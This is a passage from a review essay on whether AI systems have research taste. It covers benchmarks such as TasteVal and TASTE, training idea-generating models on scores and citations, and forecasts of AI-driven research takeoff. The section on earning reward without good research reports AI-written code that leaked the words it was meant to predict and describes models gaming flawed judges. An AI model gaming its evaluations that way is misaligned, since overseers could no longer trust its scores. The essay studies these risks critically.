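More breadth is worthwhile only on some problems. Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *AIM*, argue that it helps most when there are many plausible directions but few good ones. For example, if only one of 20 plausible directions is good, an agent that tries five has a 25% chance of finding it, and an agent that tries ten has a 50% chance. If ten of the 20 are good, trying five already gives a 98% chance of finding one, so there is little reason to try more.

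Their own agent sorts its ideas into clusters, ranks the clusters by how promising they look, and decides whether to explore a new one or continue with a good one. On ten tasks split into two groups, it beat the strongest rival system by 1.6 percentage points in one group and 4.9 in the other. Because the agent also checks whether the code matches the idea it was meant to test, and adjusts how many ideas it tries at once, the gain doesn't show how much managing breadth contributed.

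Yu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Ground, Iterate, Trace*, tried to build unusual combinations into an agent's procedure. Their agent develops a research idea in explicit steps, such as connecting two unlinked concepts from the literature through a new one, or applying an analogy to a new pair of concepts. When the same program carried out the ideas of several AI systems, this agent won more head-to-head comparisons than the others. But when the researchers removed parts of the procedure, they found that the explicit steps didn't consistently improve quality over letting the agent revise its ideas freely.

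This is a fairly direct test of the finding that papers with a few unusual combinations of sources are more often hits. The result suggests that good ideas sometimes involve such combinations, but making an agent produce them doesn't reliably improve its ideas. The two findings are only loosely comparable because AI judges rated the ideas here, while Uzzi and colleagues counted citations to finished papers.

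Models can also produce more varied ideas when they reason more before answering. *On the Effects of Reasoning Effort and Prompt-Based Diversification on Scientific Ideation Diversity* compares over 300,000 research ideas from three models at different levels of reasoning effort. Going from low to high effort increased the average difference in meaning between ideas on the same keyword by 13% to 36%. AI judges detected no change in the ideas' originality, feasibility or clarity.

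In verbalized sampling, researchers prompt the model for several possible answers together with their probabilities. At low reasoning effort, this produced at least as much variety as an ordinary prompt did at high effort, and it used at least 80% less reasoning text. But the study did not test the ideas in experiments, so it doesn't show whether the extra variety would lead to better research.

### Groups of agents

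A team of scientists can know more than any of its members. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether grouping agents leads to more varied ideas, using more than 10,000 research proposals on 20 topics. In most tests, the agents were copies of one model with different roles, such as sceptic or senior expert. Each group discussed a topic and wrote one joint proposal, and each topic had 50 separate discussions.

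The researchers measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct ideas a set of proposals contains. In pairwise comparisons, it matched human experts' judgments of which set was more varied 87% of the time. As groups grew from three agents to seven, the score rose only slightly, from about 3.1 to 3.3, so the score per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47. The larger groups' proposals were therefore no less varied overall, but the four extra agents added very little variety.

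How the agents worked together made a bigger difference. Groups of agents in junior roles scored 8.08, compared with 4.65 for groups of experts from different fields. Groups with a senior leader also produced similar proposals. When all the agents had equal standing, senior roles gave more variety than junior ones, so seniority alone doesn't explain the similarity. Chen and colleagues blame the combination of expertise and hierarchy, which may lead agents to agree with the leader too quickly.

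Two changes to the discussion kept the ideas more varied. Agents that wrote down their ideas before reading each other's started with the widest range. When agents split into subgroups, variety recovered midway through the discussion, and they criticised each other's ideas more in the second half. Psychologists developed the independent-writing method for human groups, which also tend to produce fewer ideas together than the same people would alone.

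The comparison with interdisciplinary science is loose, because calling one copy of a model a biologist and another a physicist doesn't give them the different knowledge that scientists from those fields have. But groups that mixed different models showed the same pattern, so shared knowledge is probably not the whole explanation. Less variety also isn't always worse. An AI judge rated the proposals from mixed-field experts slightly higher than those from juniors (8.50 vs. 7.88 out of 10), though the researchers didn't carry out any of the proposals to see which would work.

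### How TasteVal works

A good idea can fail because of bad code, so a medal rate mixes research taste with coding ability. Audran-Reiss and colleagues suggest using separate models for ideas and code. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, do this to measure one part of research taste, which is skill at designing experiments and interpreting the results. A run works like this:

1. The researcher, which is the model under test or a human expert, describes an experiment in words.
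2. A monitoring model rejects the description if it is too vague or dictates details of the code.
3. The coder, which is always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the results without interpreting them.
4. The researcher reads the report and decides what to try next.

The researcher has 40 hours of computing on one H100, a powerful processor for AI work, and must finish within 120 hours. Time spent thinking doesn't count towards the 40 hours. The researcher can see how well each solution does on one dataset, but the final score comes from a hidden one.

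TasteVal has eight tasks, which cover areas such as choosing training data, adapting existing models and making models resist harmful prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep these tasks secret so that models can't learn the answers in training, but they published another that they didn't use. In that task, the researcher chooses 500 million tokens (short pieces of text) from a pool of about five billion in nine languages. The coder trains a small model on the chosen text, and the score depends on how well that model predicts new text in all nine languages.

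Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each expert first spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field. At least two experts then attempted each task, with the same coder and budget as the models. They could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. The best attempt on each task became the human standard.

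The main measure is the compute multiplier:

$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{\text{computing hours the expert needs to reach a score}}{\text{computing hours the model needs to reach the same score}}$$

Two runs rarely end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the lower of the two final scores. They count the weaker run as having used its whole budget. Here are two hypothetical models and an expert who ends with a score of 1.0:

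| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Model's final score | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Score used for the comparison | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Expert's hours to reach it | 40 | 10 |
| Model's hours to reach it | 20 | 40 |
| Compute multiplier | 2 | 0.25 |

Model A matches the expert's result in half the computing time, while Model B needs four times as long. A model's overall multiplier is the geometric mean of its results, so a model that scored 2 on one task and 0.25 on another would get √(2 × 0.25), or 0.71.

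### TasteVal's results

Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026, with six runs per task. The table compares some of them with the best expert on each task. The Opus and Fable models are versions of Anthropic's Claude.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Final result relative to the expert's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 | 1.14 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75–3.70 | 1.09 |
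| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77–3.02 | 1.13 |
| Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 0.69–2.33 | 1.11 |
| Best human expert | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 | 1.01 |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.12 | 0.05–0.24 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01–0.08 | 0.22 |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose whole interval lies above 1. The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier can vary greatly from task to task. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one task, but excluding it for all models hardly changed their results.

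The human standard is demanding because it takes the best result from about three experts on each task, while a model's score averages six runs. The models were also far cheaper. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

The 2.30 figure rests partly on an indirect comparison. Once a model passes the expert's best score, comparing the two directly measures only how quickly the model reached that score. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the newest models with Opus 5.0 and convert the result into a multiple of the expert's efficiency.

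Opus 5.5 was more than twice as efficient as the experts, but its final results were only 14% better. Small differences in score can produce large differences in the multiplier because progress usually slows late in a run. If an expert reaches 0.95 after 20 hours and 1.0 after 40, a model that ends at 0.95 has a multiplier of 0.5, though its result is only 5% worse.

The best models' compute multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then. Their final results have doubled about every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration.

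### Habits of the models and the experts

Jaffe and Sherburn compared run records to see how models and experts worked. Newer models were better at finding improvements late in their computing budget. Fable 5.1 improved its result after the 30th computing hour in 43% of runs, compared with 21% for the older GPT-5. Models older than GPT-5, such as o1, often did little more than adjust the settings of their first working solution.

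TasteVal requires every model to use the whole budget, so a model that improves late has shown only that it still had something useful to try. This resembles persistence in a scientist, except that the scientist chooses to continue.

The experts were better at judging whether an improvement was real. In the runs that Jaffe and Sherburn read, the strongest experts used their first experiment to measure how much scores varied between identical runs. They later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than this variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check for noise.

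Suppose scores for identical runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.01. If an agent tests ten useless changes once each, the best will appear to raise the score by about 0.015. The agent may then keep this useless change and build on it.

The molecular biologists Dunbar studied showed similar judgement when they repeated experiments that had given surprising results, many of which did not recur. But they were usually checking results that contradicted their predictions, whereas the experts in TasteVal also doubted results they had hoped for. Repeating runs can't be essential on TasteVal, since Fable 5.1 did well without it. Jaffe and Sherburn designed the tasks to have little noise, so the habit may be more valuable on noisier tasks.

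Experts usually changed one thing per experiment, which makes it easier to tell what caused a result. Fable 5.1 tended to put several training runs into one experiment. It could still compare those runs but had fewer chances to change its plan between them. The best experts proposed about 49 experiments per run, compared with about 24 for Fable 5.1.

Fable 5.1 also rarely abandoned an idea partway through an experiment, and when it did cancel one, the reason was usually a bug. The experts cancelled 11% of the experiments they proposed, compared with 7% for Opus 5.5, 3% for Fable 5.1, and less than 1% for GPT-6 Astra. The experts also followed their experiments more closely, typically asking 28 questions per run about the coder's progress, compared with four for the models that asked any.

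Stopping a bad experiment early only loosely resembles dropping a failing project at the right time, because it loses a few hours of work, while a scientist who drops a project may lose years. Agents that cancelled more often didn't clearly get better results, since GPT-6 Astra almost never cancelled an experiment and still had a multiplier of 1.60.

### Thinking and predicting

Jaffe and Sherburn also varied how much one model thinks. Opus 5.0's compute multiplier was 0.58 at low reasoning effort, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum. This is stronger evidence than the link between long hours and output in scientists, because they set the effort themselves and left the model unchanged. But reasoning effort is only loosely like persistence, since a setting controls it and the model doesn't get tired.

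They then made Opus 5.0 think even more between experiments. It could not sit idle until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. In this version, the model often:

- predicted an experiment's score before seeing the result
- listed conditions under which it would stop an experiment
- searched the literature more widely

This version was 1.38 times as efficient as Opus 5.0 at maximum effort, but the interval ran from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain. It also cost 53% more. Even if the gain is real, it could come from the wider reading or the extra thinking rather than from the predictions. In a better test, one group of agents would write down predictions and another would do the same amount of thinking without them.

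Prediction should help in principle, because an agent that can predict an experiment's result doesn't need to use computing time to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this skill on 1,173 experiments from four of the tasks. Each model read a description of an experiment, along with earlier experiments from the same run and their scores. It then predicted the new experiment's score.

Errors here are relative to how much scores had typically changed from one experiment to the next. A simple rule that predicts no change from the last score had an average error of 0.61. Random variation makes an error of at least 0.21 unavoidable. The best models had errors about halfway between the two. They predicted results much better than the simple rule, but not well enough to skip most experiments.

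Predicting the result of an experiment is a form of judgement that is easier to measure in agents than in people. Scientists can also record predictions before an experiment, but publication records rarely include them, and scientists' memories of what they expected are unreliable.

### Does TasteVal measure taste or optimisation?

A critic could say that TasteVal measures how well a model optimises a score, which is only a small part of research. The researcher receives a problem someone else chose, and a quick, accurate score shows whether each attempt is better than the last. A model could do well by knowing many published methods and adjusting them efficiently.

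The solutions themselves support this objection. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model search the literature and sort 540 of the final solutions, 30 from each of 18 models, into four classes:

- **Tuned:** the solution follows an existing method and adjusts its settings.
- **Composed:** it combines existing methods in a way that nobody had published.
- **Modified:** it changes the structure of at least one existing method.
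- **Invented:** it contains a component that doesn't exist in the literature.

None of the 540 solutions was an invention, and a search through about 1,600 experiments from the best runs, including failed ones, found none. The human experts didn't invent anything either. Their final solutions were 20% tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. Forty hours on a fixed problem may be too little time for invention, or there may be better ways to raise the score. The result therefore shows that TasteVal doesn't require invention, but it doesn't show that models can't invent.

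Most solutions from runs with a multiplier below 0.5 were tuned, and most from runs above 0.5 were composed. This resembles the finding that successful papers by human researchers combine familiar sources in a few unusual ways. However, stronger models produced more of the composed solutions, so general ability could explain both the combinations and the scores.

Jaffe and Sherburn accept much of the objection. They say that progress on TasteVal has come mainly from "shallow and moderate optimization" and might slow if further gains required new ideas. TasteVal also doesn't test the choice of which problems to work on, though their definition of research taste includes it. Its tasks need only one processor and usually take less than ten minutes to score, so they are smaller and easier to check than most work at leading AI companies.

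TasteVal hid the score on four tasks to make them more realistic. The models knew that a score existed but not how it was calculated, so they had to find their own way to measure progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057, but with so few tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The comparison was also unfair to the models, because the experts could see the score and might have done worse without it.

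Both models responded by building their own tests. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that resembled what it expected in the hidden test. Opus 4.5 usually set aside some of its training data to test on, and the resulting scores often predicted the hidden score poorly. Deciding how to measure progress takes judgement that the ordinary tasks don't require.

TasteVal still measures more than coding or the ability to run many experiments, because every researcher uses the same coder and the multiplier is higher for those who learn more from each hour of computing. Separating the researcher from the coder doesn't seem to distort the scores much. Opus 4.8's multiplier was 0.80 when it did both jobs and 0.84 when it directed a separate coder.

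TasteVal tests the skill of planning and interpreting experiments, which Dunbar observed in laboratories, but not the choice of important problems that Hamming recommended. Nobody has shown that people with better judgement in their own research score higher on it, and the existing data include too few experts, only about three per task, to settle whether they do.

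## Can AI systems tell which research is worth doing, and can they be trained to?

TasteVal gave every model a problem that someone else had chosen. To test whether a model can choose well, researchers need a standard for a good choice. They have compared models' choices with experts' preferences, with the papers that scientists later published or cited, and with the results of carrying out the ideas. *IdeaScientist* (2026), a paper on generating research ideas, points out that such standards measure different things. Carrying out an idea is the most direct test, but it is expensive, and the result also depends on how well the idea is implemented.

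### Expert preference

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether models prefer the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers do. Judging proposals is a hard-to-verify task, which means that no quick, reliable test can establish success and people must judge it. They built the test in five steps:

1. They collected 93 proposals that researchers had written for Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship.
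2. Claude Opus 4.6 read each proposal and wrote questions that might have motivated it. The team added some questions of its own and kept 45.
3. Opus 4.6 wrote about 80 new proposals for each question, and several rounds of selection left three.
4. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and said how confident they were. Four of them scored each set.
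5. Those four split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

Before the discussions, two researchers agreed on which proposal was better only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Recordings of the discussions suggest that 17% of disagreements arose because one researcher had misread the proposal. Another 23% arose because the two had different expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalise, and 21% because they weighed importance, novelty and the chance of progress differently.

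Judgements that a researcher held with strong confidence matched those of the other pair 59% of the time before the discussions and 68% after. Baig and colleagues credit the combination of discussion and confidence. Across all confidence levels, agreement didn't improve with discussion, going from 53% to 49%. Discussion may therefore have helped researchers mainly by showing them which of their judgements were reliable. But the 68% comes from only 65 comparisons, so the rise from 59% could be chance.

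For the final test, the team kept 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence, using no proposal more than ten times. Other researchers' scores agreed with the preferred choice an estimated 77% of the time, and 83% of the time on the 50 pairs that another researcher had scored in full.

The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the preferred choice 60% of the time. Each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points, and the other models did no better than guessing within that margin. If the pairs were independent, the 17-point gap between Fable 5 and the researchers could be from about 4 to 30 points. The real uncertainty is larger because the 92 pairs were drawn from only 50 proposals.

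Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. This implies a score of about 23% on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question, where guessing would score 50%. The models seem to have used the wrong criterion on those 18 pairs. They were told not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but they often did. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 points. This suggests that part of the gap comes from misapplied instructions rather than poor judgement of research, although 18 pairs is a small sample.

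A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that the researchers in *TASTE* could discuss their judgements and the models could not. A co-author agreed that it would be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked, and also argued that a model should gain more from extra thinking than from a staged discussion. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% with more reasoning effort, but most of the other models did not improve.

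The selection of proposals may also have made the test harder for models. Opus 4.6 had already discarded the proposals it could recognise as weak, so the rest differed mostly in ways it had missed. This is a form of range restriction, and models might do better on an unfiltered set. Selection made the researchers' 77% easier to reach, because it covers only pairs on which someone had a clear preference. They hardly agreed at all on ordinary pairs.

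Experts in other fields disagree about ideas too. In *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 105 computer scientists made over 6,000 comparisons between AI-written ideas without knowing which system had produced them. Two experts who judged the same pair agreed on overall quality 56.8% of the time, counting a tie as half a vote for each side. The best AI judge matched the experts' preferences 72.56% of the time, but this figure uses a different measure, so it doesn't show that the AI judge predicts experts better than other experts do. AI judges had particular trouble assessing feasibility.

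### Later publications and citations

A field's later papers show what its researchers chose to work on, so AI research proposals can be judged against them without asking experts for opinions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents the literature of four areas of computing up to the end of 2025. The agents wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the study compared with papers from 2026.

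They first compared sources. The similarity between a proposal and a paper is

$$J = \frac{\text{sources that both cite}}{\text{sources that either cites}}$$

If each cites five sources and they share two, *J* is 2/8, or 0.25. The researchers then compared ideas in five parts: the type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. A rare match counts for more, because each part has the weight

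$$w = -\log_2 p$$

where *p* is the share of human papers that match another human paper on that part. In machine learning systems, 28% of papers shared a problem with another paper but only 4% shared an approach, so a matching approach counted about 2.6 times as much as a matching problem.

Human papers don't match each other perfectly either, so the researchers used how closely the 2026 papers matched each other as the human level. The agents reached about 26% of that level for sources and 18% for ideas. They matched problems and motivations much more often than approaches and plans. For example, one human paper and two AI proposals all tried to reduce the overhead of moving parts of a large model in and out of memory. The paper and one proposal retrained the model to reuse the parts already loaded. The other proposal left the model unchanged and predicted which parts it would need next.

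The gap remained even when the agents wrote as many proposals as there were human papers, and also when they had more information about the field. Mo, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *AGENTIDEABENCH*. When models searched the literature instead of receiving a reading list, AI critics judged their ideas more feasible and specific but no more original.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that the agents have poor research taste. Their own data give a reason to doubt that matching measures taste. Eleven experts rated a sample of the proposals and papers, and the model that matched the most human ideas got the lowest ratings:

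| Source of ideas | Match with 2026 papers' ideas (machine learning systems, no assigned topic) | Experts' overall rating (0 to 100, all areas) |
|---|---|---|
| Human papers | 13.6% | 49.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.3% | 22.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.9% | 46.9 |

Zhong and colleagues' best evidence is that experts expected proposals with no human counterpart to succeed less often (47 out of 100, against 54 for proposals with one). But the two groups of proposals received almost equal overall ratings, 38 and 39. The experts weren't told which documents came from AI, but they guessed correctly for 86% of the proposals, and this may have influenced their scores. The human papers also had an advantage because they described finished projects, and most ideas that failed would never have become papers. The six models did not include the leading ones from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, which may choose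 better.

Citations add a judgement of value, since they show which papers other researchers used. *TastyBench*, a small project from 2025, asked models to rank summaries of papers by citation velocity, the rate at which a paper gains citations. The models did badly, but the final ranking had only 38 papers, all on one narrow topic, and there were no human scores for comparison. *TastyBench* also suggests that citation velocity may be a poor measure of taste. Later models predict citations much better when the citation gap between two papers is large, as the training work described below shows.

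### Results after someone carries out the idea

Experts' opinions of a proposal can change a lot once they see the results. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si and two colleagues at Stanford recruited over 100 language processing researchers to write and review ideas. The reviewers, who didn't know who had written which idea, judged AI ideas more novel than the experts' ideas but slightly less feasible.

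Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then had 43 researchers carry out ideas from that study. They randomly assigned each researcher an idea within a preferred topic. Of the 43 ideas, 19 came from experts and 24 from AI. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote short papers on their results. A new group of 58 reviewers scored the papers from 1 to 10, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

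| Average score | Expert ideas before | Expert ideas after | AI ideas before | AI ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores fell significantly more for AI ideas than for expert ideas on every measure. The AI ideas' final scores were also lower, but with only 43 ideas, that difference could be due to chance. Initial and final scores were only weakly correlated in most cases. Among AI ideas, those first rated more exciting tended to get lower excitement scores at the end than the rest.

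For example, one AI idea proposed a way to make a model's answers suit different cultures, and reviewers liked its plan to have native speakers judge the answers. The person who carried it out used an AI judge instead to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human judges. Six AI ideas had their human evaluations replaced in this way, but excluding those ideas didn't change the conclusions. More often, the finished work exposed weaknesses that nobody had mentioned, such as missing comparisons or small improvements.

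This is strong evidence that a proposal's appeal can mislead experts, because random assignment made the two sets of projects comparable. It is weaker evidence about current models, because the AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. All of those ideas were also about new ways to prompt language models.

More recent work suggests that ideas are still a weak point for AI. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) compared AI-written economics papers with human-written ones. The AI papers were worse in execution (Cohen's *d* = 0.90) and much worse in the quality of their ideas (*d* = 2.23).

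An AI system that could predict results would not have to test every idea. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), models such as o3 did no better than chance at picking which of two AI research ideas had worked better, even when they could search for related papers. The models in TasteVal, many of them newer, predicted experimental scores fairly well, but they were given earlier results from the same run. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained small models to pick the better of two ideas, using the results of past methods on public leaderboards.

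### Training on experimental scores

A developer can also train a model to propose ideas that raise a score. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, did this with a system called MLE-Ideator. One model, the implementer, writes code for machine-learning competitions. When it gets stuck, it asks another model, the ideator, for an idea. Training the ideator works like this:

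1. The researchers collect 1,000 moments from ten competitions at which the implementer asked for help.
2. The ideator proposes several ideas for one of these moments.
3. The implementer, which doesn't change during training, gets one step to try each idea.
4. An idea earns 1 if the competition score rises, 0 if it doesn't or the code fails, and −1 if the idea is in the wrong format.
5. The training program makes ideas with above-average rewards more likely in future and the others less likely.

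The size of each adjustment depends on the idea's advantage over the rest of its group:

$$\text{advantage} = \frac{\text{reward} - \text{average reward in the group}}{\text{standard deviation of rewards in the group}}$$

If two of eight ideas raise the score and earn 1 while the other six earn 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The two successful ideas then each have an advantage of 1.7, and the other six each have one of −0.6.

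Zhang and colleagues tested the result on 51 competitions that they hadn't used in training. On their scale, 0 is the worst human entrant's score and 100 is the best. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the implementer in every row of this table:

| Ideator | Average of three runs | Best of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.6 | 52.8 |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 53.2 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 58.4 | 63.1 |
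| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.5 | 60.9 |

Training clearly helped the small Qwen model. On average, it matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet at generating research ideas. The researchers say it surpassed Claude, but that is true only of the best of three runs.

Some of the benefit of having an ideator also comes from telling the implementer to keep improving, rather than from the ideas themselves. On 22 of the easier competitions, the implementer scored 69.7 alone and 80.1 with Claude's ideas. When the researchers replaced the ideator with a fixed message telling the implementer to keep improving, it scored 75.0, which is about half the gain.

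Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, tried training on larger problems. Their system turns ideas into code and runs hundreds of experiments at once. In one task, the ideas were ways to improve how a small model learns mathematics, and the reward was the small model's accuracy. Over 40 rounds of training, the average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343, but the reward for the best idea in each round did not improve.

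In their other task, training a small language model faster, 51 of the 128 ideas in the first round were versions of two simple changes, and by the end 119 of 128 were. Complicated ideas often failed to run and received no reward, so the model learned to avoid them.

A toy example shows why a higher average can be bad for discovery. Suppose a safe idea always scores 50, while a bold one has a one-in-five chance of scoring 70 and otherwise scores 0. Bold ideas average only 14, so training on the average favours safe ones. But the best of 128 bold ideas is almost certain to score 70, and a research group needs only one such result.

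Si and colleagues tried rewarding longer reasoning and penalising similar ideas, but saw no clear gains early on and stopped. They got better results by using the scores to guide a search, without training the model that proposed the ideas. At first, half the ideas in each new batch combined earlier successes and the other half had to be completely different. Later batches relied more on earlier successes.

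In the mathematics task, this search raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, just above the 68.8% achieved by the best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment. In the other task, it cut training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the best human solution took 2.1 minutes. The search used stronger models than the training experiment did, so differences between their results can't be attributed to the methods alone.

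### Training on citations

Most research has no score that a computer can calculate in minutes. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citations instead. From 2.1 million papers, they made 720,341 pairs. The two papers in each pair came from the same field and period, but one had significantly more citations. They trained a model called Scientific Judge to pick that paper after reading both titles and abstracts and reasoning about them. It earned a reward of 1 for a correct pick and 0 otherwise.

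The table shows how training changed the accuracy of one version, based on the model Qwen3-30B:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Papers like those used in training | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Papers from 2025, after the training data ended | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Physics papers, after training only on computer science | 64.4% | 70.9% |
| Peer-review scores at a machine-learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |

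The researchers showed the model each pair in both orders and counted an answer only if it was right both times, so random guessing would score 25% and always picking the first paper would score 0%. Much of the smallest model's improvement, from 5.3% before training to 61.9% after, may therefore have come from learning to pick the same paper in both orders.

Scientific Judge then trained a second model, Scientific Thinker, to propose follow-ups to a given paper. The second model writes several ideas, and Scientific Judge compares each with all the others. An idea's reward is its share of wins:

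$$\text{reward} = \frac{\text{comparisons won}}{\text{number of ideas} - 1}$$

In a tournament of five ideas, an idea that beats three of the other four scores 0.75. One idea always wins, even if all five are bad.

A panel of three AI models preferred the trained Scientific Thinker's ideas to the untrained version's 81.5% of the time, and 83.0% of the time for follow-ups to papers published after the training period. When Tong and colleagues ran the tournament with a judge that had not learned from citations, the trained model still won 73.0% and 70.5% of the time, respectively. So most of the improvement didn't depend on citations. It may have come partly from learning to write in a way that AI models like. Nobody carried out the ideas, and Si's earlier study showed that proposals can look much less promising once someone does.

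### Earning the reward without good research

Australia funded universities partly by how many papers they published, and this seems to have backfired. Training a model on a flawed measure carries a similar risk, because the model can raise its reward without improving its research.

Suppose a judge's score is the sum of an idea's quality and its superficial appeal, which are unrelated and vary equally. The top-scoring idea out of 1,000 will be about 2.3 standard deviations above average in quality, compared with 3.2 if the judge scored quality alone. A flawed judge is therefore still useful for choosing among existing ideas. Training an AI system to raise the judge's score is riskier because it changes the ideas themselves. If appeal is easier to learn than quality, the score can rise while quality stays the same.

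A model can raise its experimental scores by reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not permit or intend. While Si and colleagues were developing their speed task, AI-written code repeatedly gave the small language model access to the words it was supposed to predict, so they rewrote the test to reveal only one word at a time. In the mathematics task, they put the scoring code where the system couldn't change it.

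These precautions don't help against ideas that follow the rules but are worth little. MLE-Ideator's reward is the same for a tiny improvement as for a breakthrough, and a useless change can earn it by luck if scores vary between runs. An idea that needs several steps to work earns nothing. Si and colleagues acknowledge that their best small-scale ideas may not work on larger models or other data, and suggest that the reward include tests of whether they do. Zhang and colleagues discuss only the cost of their method. They propose replacing some experiments with a model that predicts the results, but the ideator could exploit that model's errors too.

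A model that learns from citations could simply favour fashionable topics or famous laboratories. Tong and colleagues ran two further tests for this, one with pairs of papers linked to the same academic and one with pairs on similar topics. Training still raised accuracy by 8 to 12 points, so fame and broad topic can't explain all of the improvement. The researchers accept that other biases remain and that some important papers get few citations at first.

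Their tests also used papers that weren't written to score well with Scientific Judge, whereas Scientific Thinker was trained to do so and might find wording that wins comparisons without improving the idea. Favorable judgments from three other AI models are weak evidence against this, because models often make the same mistakes. Tong and colleagues suggest carrying out some of the ideas, which would be a much better check.

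Training on expert preferences could teach a model the experts' quirks. When Baig and colleagues showed models examples of researchers' past choices, the models often relied on crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. A reader on LessWrong worried that Anthropic could use TASTE to improve its models' research taste in general, not only for safety work. An author replied that it was unclear how far gains on one such test would carry over to others. The paper recommends TASTE mainly as a separate check on models trained by other methods. But with only 92 pairs, it could easily miss an improvement from 60% to 70%.

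## How do AI forecasts use the differences between human researchers?

Some forecasters try to predict how quickly AI would improve if AI systems did the research themselves. AI companies have a limited number of computers for experiments, so faster coding helps only up to a point. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) guessed that making coding about 100 times as fast would make AI research only about five times as fast. Larger gains would have to come from learning more from each experiment, which takes research taste.

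Forecasters use the differences between human researchers to estimate how much an AI with excellent research taste would speed up research, because nobody can yet observe a company where such an AI makes all the research decisions. If the best researchers learn three times as much from each experiment as typical ones do, an AI that matched the best could make research up to three times as fast on the same computers.

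### Research taste in the AI Futures Model

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues built the AI Futures Model and describe it in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). It simulates AI progress thousands of times, with different values for the uncertain inputs. Each simulation has three stages:

1. AI takes over all the coding at an AI company.
2. AI's research taste improves until it matches the best human researcher's.
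3. AI improves itself without human researchers, possibly as far as superintelligence. The model defines this as AI that is as far above the best humans as twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional, at almost every mental task.

The research taste parameter is the value a researcher gets from each experiment, relative to the median researcher at the company, who scores 1. The model assumes that taste follows a lognormal distribution, like the output of Shockley's scientists, and that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile scores 3.7. Each standard deviation above the median then multiplies taste by about 1.5.

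Taste enters the speed of progress through this equation:

$$\frac{\dot{S}}{S} = \frac{T \times X}{S^{\beta}}$$

*S* is software efficiency, the capability the company gets from a given amount of computing, and the left side is the growth rate of *S*. *T* is the company's taste, and *X* is how fast it can run experiments, which depends on its computers and its coding. *β* sets how much harder improvements become as the software gets better.

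In the model, *T* is the average taste of everyone at the company, which is 1.09. If an AI with a taste of 3.7 took over all the research decisions and nothing else changed, research would at first go 3.4 times as fast.

A commenter on the forecast objected to the averaging because a company's best people also set the direction for everyone else, so a real company would already get much of the benefit of their taste and AI would add less. Kokotajlo and Lifland had allowed for this in their earlier forecast by assuming that a real company is halfway, on a multiplicative scale, between one with only median researchers and one with only top researchers. The gain from a taste of 3.7 would then be the square root of 3.7, or about 1.9.

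### When taste feeds on itself

Better software produces better AI, which has better taste and so improves the software faster. The model assumes that each doubling of software efficiency raises AI's taste by *m* doublings. In the central case *m* is 0.248 and *β* is 0.315, which has the following effect if the company gets no more computers or coding:

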